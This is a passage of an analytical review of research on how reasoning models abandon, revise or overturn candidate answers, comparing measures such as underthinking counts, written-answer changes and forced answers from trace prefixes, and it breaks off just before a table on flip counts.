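All six reasoning models tested wrote some of these short thoughts on AIME 2024, and QwQ-32B wrote the most. With L set to 100, the count rose steadily with human-rated difficulty on MATH500 and was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Wang and colleagues found the same patterns, and difficulty is an equally good explanation here.

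The measure is easy to compute and reproduce, but it cannot distinguish dropping a good line from dropping a bad one. In the earlier example about integers divisible by 2 or 3, the model in one invented trace dropped a line that was one subtraction from the answer, and in another it rightly dropped a misreading of the question. Both abandoned thoughts are short, so each adds one to the count. A quick check that confirms the answer would also add one.

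The measure doesn't count good lines that the model drops after a few hundred tokens. Zhang and colleagues introduce the problem with a DeepSeek-R1 response that has 74 thoughts of around 150 tokens each. At a threshold of 100 tokens, thoughts of that length would not count as underthinking. Because the measure is a count and not a proportion, a longer trace will usually score higher even if its thoughts are no shorter on average.

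Zhang and colleagues present the length rule as a heuristic. When they later intervened in a model's reasoning, they used a process reward model (a separate model that scores intermediate reasoning steps) to decide which abandoned thoughts were worth pursuing.

Other papers avoid some of these problems or use "underthinking" differently. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) proposes the failed-step fraction, the share of reasoning steps marked as failed. This share doesn't automatically grow with trace length, though someone still has to decide which steps failed. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* uses "underthinking" to mean a model's failure to lengthen its reasoning appropriately on questions that it gets wrong. A model could do that while following a single line throughout, so the results aren't direct evidence about abandoned lines.

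### Letting the model finish the line

In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) plotted the rank of the first correct thought in a trace for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH500 and for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024. A rank of 1 means that the first thought could have led to the right answer. They report that the models often find a reliable thought early and then switch many more times.

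Unlike the underthinking score, a rank is the same whether the trace continues for 500 or 5,000 more tokens. But it also doesn't depend on how the trace ended. A model that finds a good approach first, reaches the right answer and then checks it in three other ways gets the same rank as one that drops the approach and answers wrongly, though only the second has underthought. The main text also doesn't explain how Peng and colleagues judged the thoughts for this plot, and a tendency to accept innocuous openings as correct would push the ranks towards 1.

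They used a more informative test to build training data. For each thought in a trace, they gave the model only the question and that thought, and had it continue to a final answer. To keep it on that line, they made it almost unable to produce words such as "wait", "but" and "however". The thought counted as promising only if the continuation reached the right answer. Unlike a judge, this model is not given the right answer, and it is the same model that abandoned the thought.

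For Qwen3-8B, 1,757 of 15,185 thoughts passed this test and a filter that removed overly long cases. Across four models, the share ranged from 11.6% to 13.8%. The problems came from an olympiad-level collection, and the traces averaged 13 to 15 thoughts, nearly two of them promising. Some viable lines will have failed the test because they depended on an earlier thought or because the ban on switching words interfered. Peng and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to review a sample of the rejected thoughts alongside a reference solution, and it classified about 8% as potentially viable. Including such thoughts would raise the promising share to nearly a fifth.

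This test would be more convincing with a control in which the model answers from the question alone with the same words suppressed. If the model often succeeds there, a thought that only restates the question will often pass too. The reported share also combines traces with right and wrong final answers, so it doesn't estimate how often underthinking causes a failure.

Peng and colleagues also collected traces in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro had judged the first thought to be wrong, and had the models continue from there before any extra training. Qwen3-8B still reached the right answer 23.5% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B 13.2%. A model that always stayed on its first line would have missed most of those answers.

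### Puzzles where a program can check

In puzzles with strict rules, a program can determine whether an abandoned line could still have succeeded. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for logic-grid puzzles, the 24 Game (combining given numbers to make 24) and planning problems. A language model translates each step of a trace into a formal operation, and a program uses these operations to build a tree of everything the reasoning model has established. When the reasoning model leaves a branch, the program checks whether a correct solution was still reachable from it. For the logic puzzles, it compares the branch with the unique solution, and for the planning problems, it runs a planner from that point.

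The main analysis covers Qwen3-8B. In half of the steps flagged as underthinking based on switching words, the model left a branch that could no longer succeed. So in these puzzles, switching words such as "alternatively" marked justified switches about as often as premature ones.

Li and colleagues also had four annotators review the flagged steps. The annotators confirmed only 27% of those flagged by switching words and 32% of those flagged by the tree method. Li and colleagues note that it is rarely clear from the text whether an abandoned branch was still viable, so they also showed the annotators the branch's history. The low agreement is a reason for caution about every measure that relies on reading the trace, including the judges' ratings in Wang and colleagues' study. It also leaves some doubt about the tree method, since its program can only check what the language model translated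 correctly.

Li and colleagues then compared traces of the same length on the same kind of puzzle. Traces in which the model abandoned a viable branch had only 1.07 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer. Committing to an answer that contradicted the model's own results multiplied the odds by about 10. Abandoning a branch mostly wasted tokens. In the median case, the model spent about 21% of the trace elsewhere before returning to the branch. Li and colleagues conclude that underthinking wastes effort but that the model usually still reaches the answer.

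Comparing traces of equal length removes much of the influence of difficulty, but it may also hide some of the harm. If abandoning a good line reduces accuracy by making the trace longer, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake, this comparison will miss that effect. The puzzles also have limited options, so a model that drops the right branch has a fair chance of returning to it, which may not be true in competition mathematics.

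## Comparing the successive answers a model writes down

A written answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, while deciding whether an abandoned line would have worked takes judgement. In October 2025, Kang and colleagues used written answers to measure how often reasoning models change their answers as they work. They did not prompt the models to review their work or cut the traces short, so every change they counted was spontaneous.

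The eight open-weight models had between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. Four were trained with reinforcement learning: MiMo-7B-RL, gpt-oss-20b, Magistral-Small and DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1. The other four, Qwen3-8B and three small models trained on R1's output, learned from the traces of larger models.

Each model wrote 3,427 traces on 1,318 problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the AMC (an easier American competition), OlympiadBench (a set of olympiad-level problems) and MATH500. It attempted each AIME problem 32 times but each OlympiadBench and MATH500 problem only once, so the 60 AIME problems account for 56% of the traces.

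### Extracting and marking the answers

A language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each trace line by line and listed every answer to the whole question. It could complete a trivial last step. For example, if the problem asked for the remainder after division by 1,000 and a line gave the full number as 123,456, the model recorded 456. It did not judge whether the answers were right. A rule-based program then checked each one against the answer key.

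Comparing each candidate with the next gives five types of change. In the earlier example about integers divisible by 2 or 3, where the right answer is 67, they would look like this:

| Change | Example | Kang and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 67, then 67 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong to the same wrong answer | 83, then 83 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 83, then 51 | None |
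| Wrong to right (repair) | 83, then 67 | Corrective |
| Right to wrong (overturning) | 67, then 51 | None |

Four people checked 426 answers extracted from 100 traces and judged 94% of the extractions correct. This measures how often the extractor picked out something that wasn't a valid answer, but not how many answers it missed. Kang and colleagues also tried a second language model and a second prompt, and the first candidate answer appeared at similar points in the traces each time.

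The extractor's 6% error rate matters because the changes of interest make up only a few percent of reflections. If it mistakes an intermediate number for an answer between two correct ones, it records an overturning and a repair that never happened. Most of its errors can't have had this effect, because repairs would then have been more common than they were. But some of the counted changes are probably artefacts.

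### Confirmation and small gains

The confirmatory share, over 90%, was similarly high in every model and on every test set. Repairs mostly made up less than 2%.

That majority is large partly because the extractor was instructed to record an answer every time the model restated it. If a model writes "so the answer is 67" and then "therefore, 67" on the next line, the second statement counts as a reflection even though the model hasn't reconsidered anything.

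Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They had GPT-5 label the steps in traces from four open-weight models and identify rechecks, in which a model verifies something it has already worked out. About 85–95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result. Rechecks include checks of intermediate results, so they aren't the same as Kang and colleagues' reflections. The labels also covered only two outcomes, confirming a result and correcting an error, so there was no label for a recheck that replaced a right result with a wrong one.

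Kang and colleagues report that models used 16.8% to 47.8% of their tokens after the first candidate answer. (The average token counts in their appendix give a lower range, 15% to 41%.) Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 points between the first candidate and the final answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* cites an earlier finding that o1-like models reached the right answer in their first solution in over 92% of cases, yet later solutions took about 40% of the tokens.

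A separate experiment suggests that the small gain is real. Kang and colleagues trained a detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it wrote a candidate answer. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% accuracy of the model's first candidates in the trace analysis.

The gain was very uneven across the test sets. These figures are averages over the eight models, calculated from the paper's appendix:

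| Test | Candidates per trace | First candidate right | Net gain by the final answer | Share of tokens after the first candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.7 | 73.3% | +0.6 points | 22% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.4 | 62.1% | +2.1 points | 20% |
| AMC | 4.6 | 88.5% | +0.6 points | 32% |
| OlympiadBench | 4.8 | 69.2% | +6.0 points | 31% |
| MATH500 | 5.6 | 90.9% | +3.8 points | 47% |

Some of the gain on OlympiadBench and MATH500 may come from how answers are graded. AIME answers are always whole numbers, but answers on the other two sets can be expressions or have several parts. A first candidate that is incomplete, or in a form the grading program doesn't recognise, would be marked wrong even if the model's working was sound. If the final answer then gave the same result in full and in a recognised form, it would look as if the model had corrected a mistake.

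Jiang, Dong and colleagues make the stronger claim in *FoE* that the first solution in a trace is the best one and that later alternatives can be harmful. Kang and colleagues' results don't support this as a general rule about final answers, since accuracy rose in 35 of their 40 pairings of a model with a test. Both findings could hold if later solutions are individually less accurate, perhaps because models write more of them when struggling, but the models still usually choose well between them.

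### The risk to each right answer

Kang and colleagues express each type of change as a share of all reflections. The risk to a right answer is a different number: overturnings divided by the right candidates that the model went on to reconsider. Their tables allow a rough estimate. Every repair turns a wrong trace right and every overturning turns a right one wrong, so over any set of traces

final right answers − first right answers = repairs − overturnings

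Qwen3-8B's traces contain about 17,200 candidates and therefore about 13,700 reflections. The number of right answers rose by about 113 between the first candidate and the final answer. If 2% of the reflections changed a wrong answer to a right one, there were about 275 such repairs, so about 162 reflections overturned a right answer. The first candidate was right 78.5% of the time. If later candidates were right equally often, the model reconsidered a right answer about 10,800 times and overturned it 1.5% of the time.

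The same calculation for the other seven models gives rates between 0.8% (gpt-oss-20b) and 2.1% (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B). These are closer to upper bounds than best estimates, because repairs were mostly below 2% of reflections. If only 1% of Qwen3-8B's reflections were repairs, its overturning rate would be about 0.2%. The calculation also assumes that the last candidate in the trace matches the final answer.

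A rate per reflection understates the risk that a right answer will be overturned, because a trace contains several reflections. Qwen3-8B got the first candidate right in about 2,690 traces. If its estimated 162 overturnings all fell in different traces, they would affect about 6% of that number. The rate per trace is also less sensitive to how the extractor treats restatements, because recording more of them adds reflections but not traces.

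Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on Qwen3-8B's traces and measured how often a wrong candidate was followed by a right one. Across versions of these models, this happened between 3.6% and 5.9% of the time. So a wrong answer was more likely to become right than the estimates above suggest for a right answer becoming wrong, but the next candidate was still usually wrong.

Accuracy fell between the first candidate and the final answer in three of the 40 pairings, so the models in those pairings must have replaced more correct answers with wrong ones than the reverse. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 53.3% to 52.1% on AIME 2024, a net loss of about 12 traces out of 960. On the AMC, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B lost a net 7 traces out of 332 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 lost 2. Losses this small could easily be due to chance.

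### More reflection on easier problems

The models wrote the most candidate answers on MATH500, the easiest set, and the fewest on the two AIME sets. The exceptions were gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which wrote slightly more candidates on AIME 2024 than on MATH500. Both still spent a larger share of their tokens on reflection on MATH500. Long and colleagues likewise found the highest share of reflective steps on MATH500 for all four of their models, including these two.

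Kang and colleagues conclude that the amount of reflection is poorly matched to problem difficulty. The models spent a similar number of tokens on reflection across the test sets, averaging 2,100 on MATH500 and between 2,600 and 2,900 on each of the others. The number of tokens they used to reach a first answer varied much more, from 2,300 on MATH500 to 11,100 on AIME 2025.

Models reconsider right answers most often on the problems where their first answer is most likely to be right. Qwen3-8B's first candidate was right in 92.2% of MATH500 traces, and it wrote about six more candidates per trace. On AIME 2025, its first candidate was right 67.9% of the time, and it wrote fewer than three more. If each reflection had the same chance of overturning a right answer, the model would overturn about three times as many per 100 traces on MATH500 as on AIME 2025.

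However, few of those losses can be permanent, because only 13 of Qwen3-8B's 500 MATH500 traces ended with a wrong answer. On AIME 2025, 280 of 960 traces ended wrong, so far more permanent losses are possible. The model is probably also more likely to overturn a correct answer on hard problems, where it has less reason to be sure.

Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Know When to Stop*. They define answer drift as occurring when a trace's last candidate answer is wrong although an earlier one was right. A trace that abandons a right answer but returns to it by the end doesn't count. They tested their main model, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron from NVIDIA, on four sets of hard mathematics problems. Drift was most common on AIME 2025, the set on which the model was least accurate.

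### Rates outside mathematics and after prompted reviews

Counts of how often models spontaneously overturn their answers seem to be scarce outside mathematics. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* comes closest, with traces on cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-car puzzle, as well as mathematics. However, its automated judge checked for changes of strategy rather than changes of answer. The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model that the researchers trained with reinforcement learning.

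Traces with a change of strategy were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for other traces. Most of that gap comes from pooling the three tasks. Rush Hour supplied over 80% of the traces with a change, and the model solved almost none of those puzzles whether or not it changed strategy. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a change and 32.7% without. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced this difference from 18 points to about 8. On crosswords, traces with a change were right more often (20.1% against 9.6%), but the difference was not statistically significant after a similar adjustment.

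The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1, but the results are hard to use. They report the share of traces with a change as 0.25% or less in the text but 4.96% in a table. R1 was also right in only about half of its MATH500 traces, although Kang and colleagues measured 98.4% for the updated version.

Most of the other available rates, including those for the newest models, come from prompted reviews. *SciΠvot* (2026) tests models on the judgements that a lead scientist would make at turning points in automated research projects. In one experiment, five models answered and then reconsidered twice, with no feedback on whether they were right. They fixed 422 errors and introduced 302 in the first review, then fixed 264 and introduced 305 in the second. Their average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0%, then fell to 42.3%. One model, Terra, rose from 29.2% to 52.0%, then fell to 42.7%.

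These counts and accuracies imply about 2,500 answers at each stage, which is enough to convert the counts into rates. *The Illusion of Insight* also includes a prompted second pass and gives enough detail to calculate rates for it.

| Source and setting | Right answers overturned | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues: eight reasoning models, mathematics, unprompted | About 0.8–2.1% of right candidates per reflection, if 2% of reflections are repairs | Mostly under 2% of all reflections |
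| Kang and colleagues: two fine-tuned small models, mathematics, unprompted | – | 3.6–5.9% of wrong candidates per reflection |
| Zhang: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one prompted revision | 4.2% of right answers | – |
| *The Illusion of Insight*: Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics, prompted second pass | 23% of right answers | 23% of wrong answers |
| *The Illusion of Insight*: Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords, prompted second pass | 62% of right answers | 7% of wrong answers |
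| *SciΠvot*: five models, first prompted review | About 31% of right answers | About 28% of wrong answers |
| *SciΠvot*: five models, second prompted review | About 28% of right answers | About 19% of wrong answers |

The prompted rates are mostly far higher, but they don't show that newer models, or models working outside mathematics, spontaneously overturn their answers more often. A prompt to reconsider encourages a change, and *SciΠvot*'s models could also read more of the project before answering again. Starting accuracy was below 45% in all the rows for *SciΠvot* and *The Illusion of Insight*, so the models may have been unsure of many of their right answers. Small models also often give two different answers to the same question without being prompted to reconsider, and comparing one pass with the next doesn't separate that variation from the effect of the prompt.

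The same revision procedure can affect accuracy differently depending on the task. Zhang found that prompted revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 pairings on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K. A yes-or-no question has only one other answer, so any change to a right answer makes it wrong.

Reasoning models also often keep wrong answers when they could revise them. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* reports that two models trained on R1's output kept a wrong answer in over 70% of cases.

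### What written answers don't show

Counting candidates misses every line of reasoning that a model drops before it reaches an answer. The earlier invented trace that ends in a guess of 70 has only that one candidate, so it contains no reflections. On hard problems, most of the reasoning comes before the first candidate, including about 79% of the tokens in Kang and colleagues' traces on the two AIME sets. Their results are therefore compatible with a lot of underthinking or with very little.

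A model can also reach the right answer and never replace it, yet fail to give it as a final answer. Lee and colleagues describe two AIME 2025 problems on which the Nemotron model reached the right answer several times. On one of them it wrote, "Maybe the answer is 279, but I need to verify." That was correct, but the model kept checking until it ran out of tokens and never gave a final answer. Each step from one candidate answer to the next would count as a confirmation here. Lee and colleagues' definition of drift also seems to exclude this trace, because the last candidate they show is right.

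A model's trace can also conclude the right answer while its reply gives a wrong one. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), which examines conversations where a user pushes back over several turns, has a category for these cases. Kang and colleagues' extractor read only the trace, so it would list no wrong candidate in such a case.

In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a model forms a preliminary guess as soon as it reads a question, often without writing it down, and reflects excessively when its reasoning conflicts with that guess. If so, comparing written answers would miss a change from an unwritten guess to the first written answer.

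There are also signs that models settle on an answer before they write it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b typically converged on its final answer 43–68% of the way through a trace, depending on the dataset. In Kang and colleagues' MATH500 traces, the same model's first written answer came after about 73% of the tokens. The two studies used different methods, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a model may have reached, doubted and changed an answer before writing one down.

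## Forcing answers out of unfinished reasoning

To find answers that a model hasn't written down, researchers cut a finished trace at some point, throw away the rest and make the model answer at once. Doing this at many points gives a series of forced answers, from one based on the question alone to one based on the whole trace.

### From prefixes to a rate

Caldarella and colleagues let the model write a full reasoning trace, then split it at the line breaks. They gave the model every prefix of the trace in turn, starting with the empty one. After each prefix they added the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of a final-answer box, so the model could do little except fill in the box. A small separate model extracted the answer, and the researchers checked it against the answer key.

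Applied to the earlier invented trace about integers divisible by 2 or 3, where the right answer is 67, the method might give these results:

| Last line the model sees | Forced answer |
|---|---|
| (none) | 50 |
| Fifty are divisible by 2 and 33 by 3. | 83 |
| The 16 multiples of 6 are in both groups. | 67 |
| So the answer is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67. | 67 |
| Wait, numbers like 6 and 12 are in both groups. | 67 |
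| Taking out the overlap leaves 51. | 51 |

The model first gives the right answer when it is forced to stop reasoning one line before it writes 67. The model's final answer is wrong, so this is a case of harmful overthinking.

Formally, let Aᵢ be the model's answer after line i of a trace with N lines, and let y be the right answer. The first right prefix ends at

τ = the smallest i for which Aᵢ = y

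A trace shows harmful overthinking if τ exists and the final answer, A_N, differs from y. The harmful overthinking rate is

H = traces with harmful overthinking / all traces

The definition depends only on whether any forced answer is correct and whether the last answer is correct. It includes a trace whose forced answer is correct after only one of 400 lines and wrong at the end, but excludes a trace that loses the correct answer and recovers it by the end.

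### Results for two language models

Most of the experiments by Caldarella and colleagues used models that reason about images. They also tested two open-weight models, Qwen3 and InternS1, on text alone, using GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and AIME 2025.

| Model and test | Right with no reasoning | Right after the full trace | Right at some prefix | Harmful overthinking | Share of wrong final answers |
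|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% | 50% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% | 80% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% | 57% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% | 55% |

The last column divides the harmful overthinking rate by the share of questions the model got wrong. On AIME 2025, Qwen3 would have given the right answer at some earlier point in four out of five of the questions it got wrong.

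Caldarella and colleagues present the "right at some prefix" column as the accuracy of an ideal strategy that stops at the first prefix yielding a right answer. For Qwen3, this strategy would add about 22 points on GPQA and 33 points on AIME 2025. These gains aren't separate evidence of harm, because they equal the harmful overthinking rate by definition.

Qwen3's traces on AIME 2025 averaged 372.5 lines, but the shortest prefix that led to a right answer averaged 29.9 lines. Answering with no reasoning was still far less accurate than finishing the trace, so the reasoning gained many more right answers than it lost.

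The samples are probably small, though the paper doesn't give the number of questions for either text test. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, but the percentages match whole numbers out of 36, not 30. If each model had 36 traces, 12 of them showed harmful overthinking, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

The image experiments were larger, covering five models and six benchmarks that averaged about 1,000 questions. Stopping at the first prefix that led to a correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average.

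### What changed after the last right prefix

Caldarella and colleagues collected 4,842 harmful traces from the image experiments. For each one, they gave another model, Qwen3.6-35B, the complete trace and the last prefix that produced a right answer. The model classified the main error in the reasoning after that prefix as visual (misreading the image), computational or logical.

Calculation errors were never the largest category for any model on any benchmark, and they often made up less than 10% of errors. Logical errors were the largest category for all five models on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with images, and for four of the five on MathVista, a similar set. Visual errors were more often the largest category on benchmarks that depend on perception. In one visual case, a model correctly counted six missing bricks, then claimed that two were missing on the right side and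 answered five.

These proportions may not apply to text-only reasoning, since there was no such breakdown for Qwen3 or InternS1. The "logical" category also includes any change of answer that no new evidence justifies. If the model guessed the right answer and then switched to another guess, the judge would probably have used this category, because it had none for an early answer that was right by luck.

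### Stopping sooner

If continued reasoning leads models to abandon correct answers, stopping it early might prevent some of those errors. Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that works without an answer key and stops the reasoning when the forced answer has stayed the same for K steps in a row.

| Rule | Accuracy | Average lines | Harmful overthinking | Accuracy plus harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
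| No early stopping | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% | 76.6% |
| K = 5 | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% | 82.7% |
| K = 2 | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% | 77.3% |

Early stopping made the traces much shorter, but it lowered accuracy and increased the reported rate of harmful overthinking. Caldarella and colleagues conclude that wasting tokens and losing right answers are separate problems.

The rise in the rate is questionable. Under the paper's definition, accuracy plus harmful overthinking is the share of questions with a right answer at some prefix. Cutting a trace short only removes prefixes, so this sum could not rise if the three rows described the same traces. Yet it rises from 76.6% to 82.7% with K = 5. The rows may come from different traces, or the rate may have a different denominator here.

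The fall in accuracy doesn't depend on that calculation. It shows that the rule did not achieve the gains possible with the ideal stopping point, because an answer that stays the same is often wrong. In another comparison, a model trained to decide when to reason wrote about half as many lines as one trained to reason at length. Its rate was somewhat lower (8.6% against 11.1%) and its accuracy was almost the same. The training methods also differed.

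### The lucky-guess objection

Finding the first right prefix requires the answer key. Huang and colleagues had criticised the same kind of help in earlier work on self-correction, where experimenters used the key to decide when a model should stop revising. The search also gives the model many chances to be right, since a trace with 100 lines has 101 forced answers and only one of them needs to be right.

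Suppose a model knows nothing about a four-option question. It picks an option at random, and each time it changes its answer, it picks one of the other three at random. Its final answer is right 25% of the time, however often it changes.

| Changes of answer | Right at some prefix | Harmful overthinking | Share of wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 33% |
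| 2 | 67% | 42% | 56% |
| 5 | 90% | 65% | 87% |
| 10 | 99% | 74% | 98% |

On GPQA, in 50% of the cases where Qwen3's final answer was wrong, and 57% for InternS1, the model had given the right answer when forced to answer earlier in its reasoning. A model that guessed evenly among the options and changed its answer about twice would produce the same shares. Real models are unlikely to guess this evenly, because they tend to waver between two favourite options, which gives fewer lucky hits if neither is right. Still, we can't tell from the GPQA figures alone whether the models lost answers they had worked out.

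AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing is much less of a problem, but a model can still be right by luck. Suppose that, at every point in a trace, the model would give the right answer 5% of the time if forced, because it is considering that answer but isn't close to settling on it. With 16 independent forced answers, at least one would be right 56% of the time, and with several hundred, at least one almost certainly would be. Answers forced from neighbouring prefixes aren't fully independent, because the prefixes share most of their text, but over 372 lines even partly independent answers give the model many chances to be right.

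Qwen3 also answered 25% of the AIME 2025 questions correctly with no reasoning, while a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. The model may have done some of the work internally or remembered published solutions. If it remembered an answer and then failed to derive it, the trace would count as harmful overthinking even though the reasoning never reached that answer.

#### The reply from open-ended questions

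Caldarella and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that if random fluctuation explained their results, harmful overthinking should be most common on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is most likely to be right. Instead, across the image benchmarks, among questions that a model got right at some prefix, the final answer was wrong for 24% of open-ended questions and 11% of multiple-choice ones.

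This is good evidence that blind guessing isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out subtler kinds of luck. If a model gets a multiple-choice question right by luck partway through, its final answer still has a fair chance of being right. Lucky hits are rarer on open-ended questions, but the model will probably finish with a different answer, so nearly every lucky hit counts as harmful overthinking.

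The two formats also contain different questions. In the text-only experiments, the multiple-choice test is GPQA and the open-ended one is AIME 2025, where Qwen3's traces had three times as many lines and so as many more chances of a correct forced answer. Using the same questions in both formats would make the comparison fairer. Another useful control would be to pick one wrong option for each multiple-choice question and count how often it appears as a forced answer and then disappears. If the right option appears and disappears no more often than the wrong one, the method is mostly recording wavering between options.

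Some evidence suggests that early lucky hits are uncommon on open-ended problems. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports forced answers from two small conventional models, Qwen 2.5-3B and 7B, on 200 GSM8K questions. Of the questions that the models eventually got right, fewer than 4% were already right after the first step, and accuracy then rose gradually. But that figure comes from a single early forced answer per question, on short solutions to school problems, so we can't infer from it how often a lucky hit occurs somewhere among a few hundred forced answers.

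Caldarella and colleagues also repeated one image experiment with three random seeds, two forcing sentences and two answer extractors. The first prefix that produced a right answer came at similar points each time, which would be surprising if its position were purely random. However, many questions need no reasoning, and the researchers assigned the full trace length to questions that were never solved. Agreement on these two groups of questions could account for much of the correlation between runs.

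#### Errors in the other direction

Forcing can also make a model look less capable than it is. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) classifies cases in which a forced answer was wrong but the model reached the right one when allowed to continue. In 30% of them, the model gave an intermediate result, such as a partial sum. In another 11%, the answer had the right magnitude but a small error, such as a wrong sign or an index off by one. The paper compares forcing to making a student write a final answer in the middle of a calculation. The problem fades when the answer is forced later in the reasoning, where answering is a natural next step.

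A forced answer of 83 after "Fifty are divisible by 2 and 33 by 3" doesn't mean that the model has overlooked the numbers divisible by both. Wrong answers forced too early like this delay the first prefix that yields a right answer and can hide some right answers completely, which would lower the measured rate. Lucky guesses raise it, and the two errors may not cancel out.

### Estimating a success rate at each prefix

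One remedy is to force many answers at each prefix. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) did this for two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They cut AIME 2025 traces at the ends of sentences, about every 1,000 tokens, and generated 100 answers from each prefix. The success rate at each point is the share of those answers that were correct.

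Sampling many forced answers from the same point in the reasoning shows whether the model can reliably give the right answer there or only gets it occasionally. A single right answer could come from a point where the model succeeds 5% of the time or 95% of the time. With 100 answers, the two are easy to tell apart, since a true rate of 5% will rarely give more than about 10 right answers.

In traces that ended right, the success rate typically climbed towards 100% in several stages, with some reversals. In traces that ended wrong, it stayed low but fluctuated a lot, so an experimenter who took only one answer per prefix would sometimes get a correct one by chance. This pattern also suggests that most of these small models' failed traces never reached a point where the model would reliably answer correctly, though the published plots summarise many traces and could hide exceptions.

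Wolf and colleagues also measured how the success rate changed from one phrase such as "wait" to the next in successful traces. Most changes were small, but reconsidering sometimes made success less likely and in a few cases made it much more likely. When the researchers instead ended each attempt and restarted the model with "Wait", success rates sometimes rose from below 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds, while in other traces they fell or stayed the same.

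Failed traces also often looped. With ordinary random sampling, 48% of the smallest model's failed traces returned to a line the model had already rejected, compared with 28% for a 14-billion-parameter version. A looping trace keeps producing prefixes without making progress, which gives a one-answer method more chances to reach the correct answer by luck.

The success rate partly measures what the model could still work out in a short time, because each forced answer could use up to 1,024 tokens, enough to finish a nearly complete calculation. Wolf and colleagues plot the success rate but do not count lost answers. Counting them would require choosing thresholds, for example treating an answer as lost if the success rate goes above 80% and the trace then ends with a wrong answer.

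### Filtering out brief flips

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used less computation to handle fluctuations in the forced answers, by forcing one answer after every sentence and discounting changes that quickly reversed. They tested four Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b, the last at two levels of reasoning effort, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 questions with numerical answers and two kinds of tool-use task.

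They call a change a transient flip if the model leaves an answer and returns to it after at most three steps. To filter these out, they accept a new answer only when it has held for k steps in a row. With k = 3, a trace on a multiple-choice question might look like this:

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | B | B | B | C | B | B | B | D | D | D |
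| After filtering | – | – | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | D |

The answer changes three times in the raw series and once in the filtered one, from B to D. If the right answer is C, this trace meets the definition of harmful overthinking because of sentence 4, but C never appears in the filtered series. If the right answer is B, the model abandons it in both series.

Most raw changes vanish under this filter:

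| Model and test | Changes per trace, raw | Changes per trace, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, numerical answers | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b (high effort), numerical answers | 13.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA Diamond | 10.9 | 1.5 |

On GPQA Diamond, about six in every seven changes disappeared. The raw figure of 10.9 is the relevant one for the guessing calculation, in which two changes were enough to match the results of Caldarella and colleagues. Real traces change their forced answers far more often, although many changes go back and forth between the same options.

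On the multiple-choice questions, the forced answer stayed the same from the empty prefix to the end in 50% to 68% of traces, depending on the model. On numerical questions, it stayed the same in 8% to 31% of traces. The numerical answers all fit in a single token, which probably makes lucky guesses more likely than on AIME.

Datta and colleagues wanted to save tokens, so they counted every change of answer, not only changes from right to wrong. Their results therefore don't give a corrected rate of harmful overthinking, but they do show that a single forced answer per prefix is a noisy measurement, so a study of lost answers should report its rate with and without brief flips. The filter can also remove real cases. If a model finishes a correct derivation and slips in the next sentence, its right answer is too brief for a filter that waits for three sentences.

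### Flip counts that don't add up

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used a related design in *When More Thinking Hurts*. They set a token budget for each trace, from 500 to 16,000 in steps of 500, and ended the reasoning when the model reached it. If the model tried to finish early, they added "Wait" to keep it going. They then compared each problem's answers at neighbouring budgets. The main results are for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. They report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, answers changed from correct to wrong more often than from wrong to correct.

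The published counts can't support this. Each row of the table is supposed to cover all changes from one budget up to 16,000 tokens:

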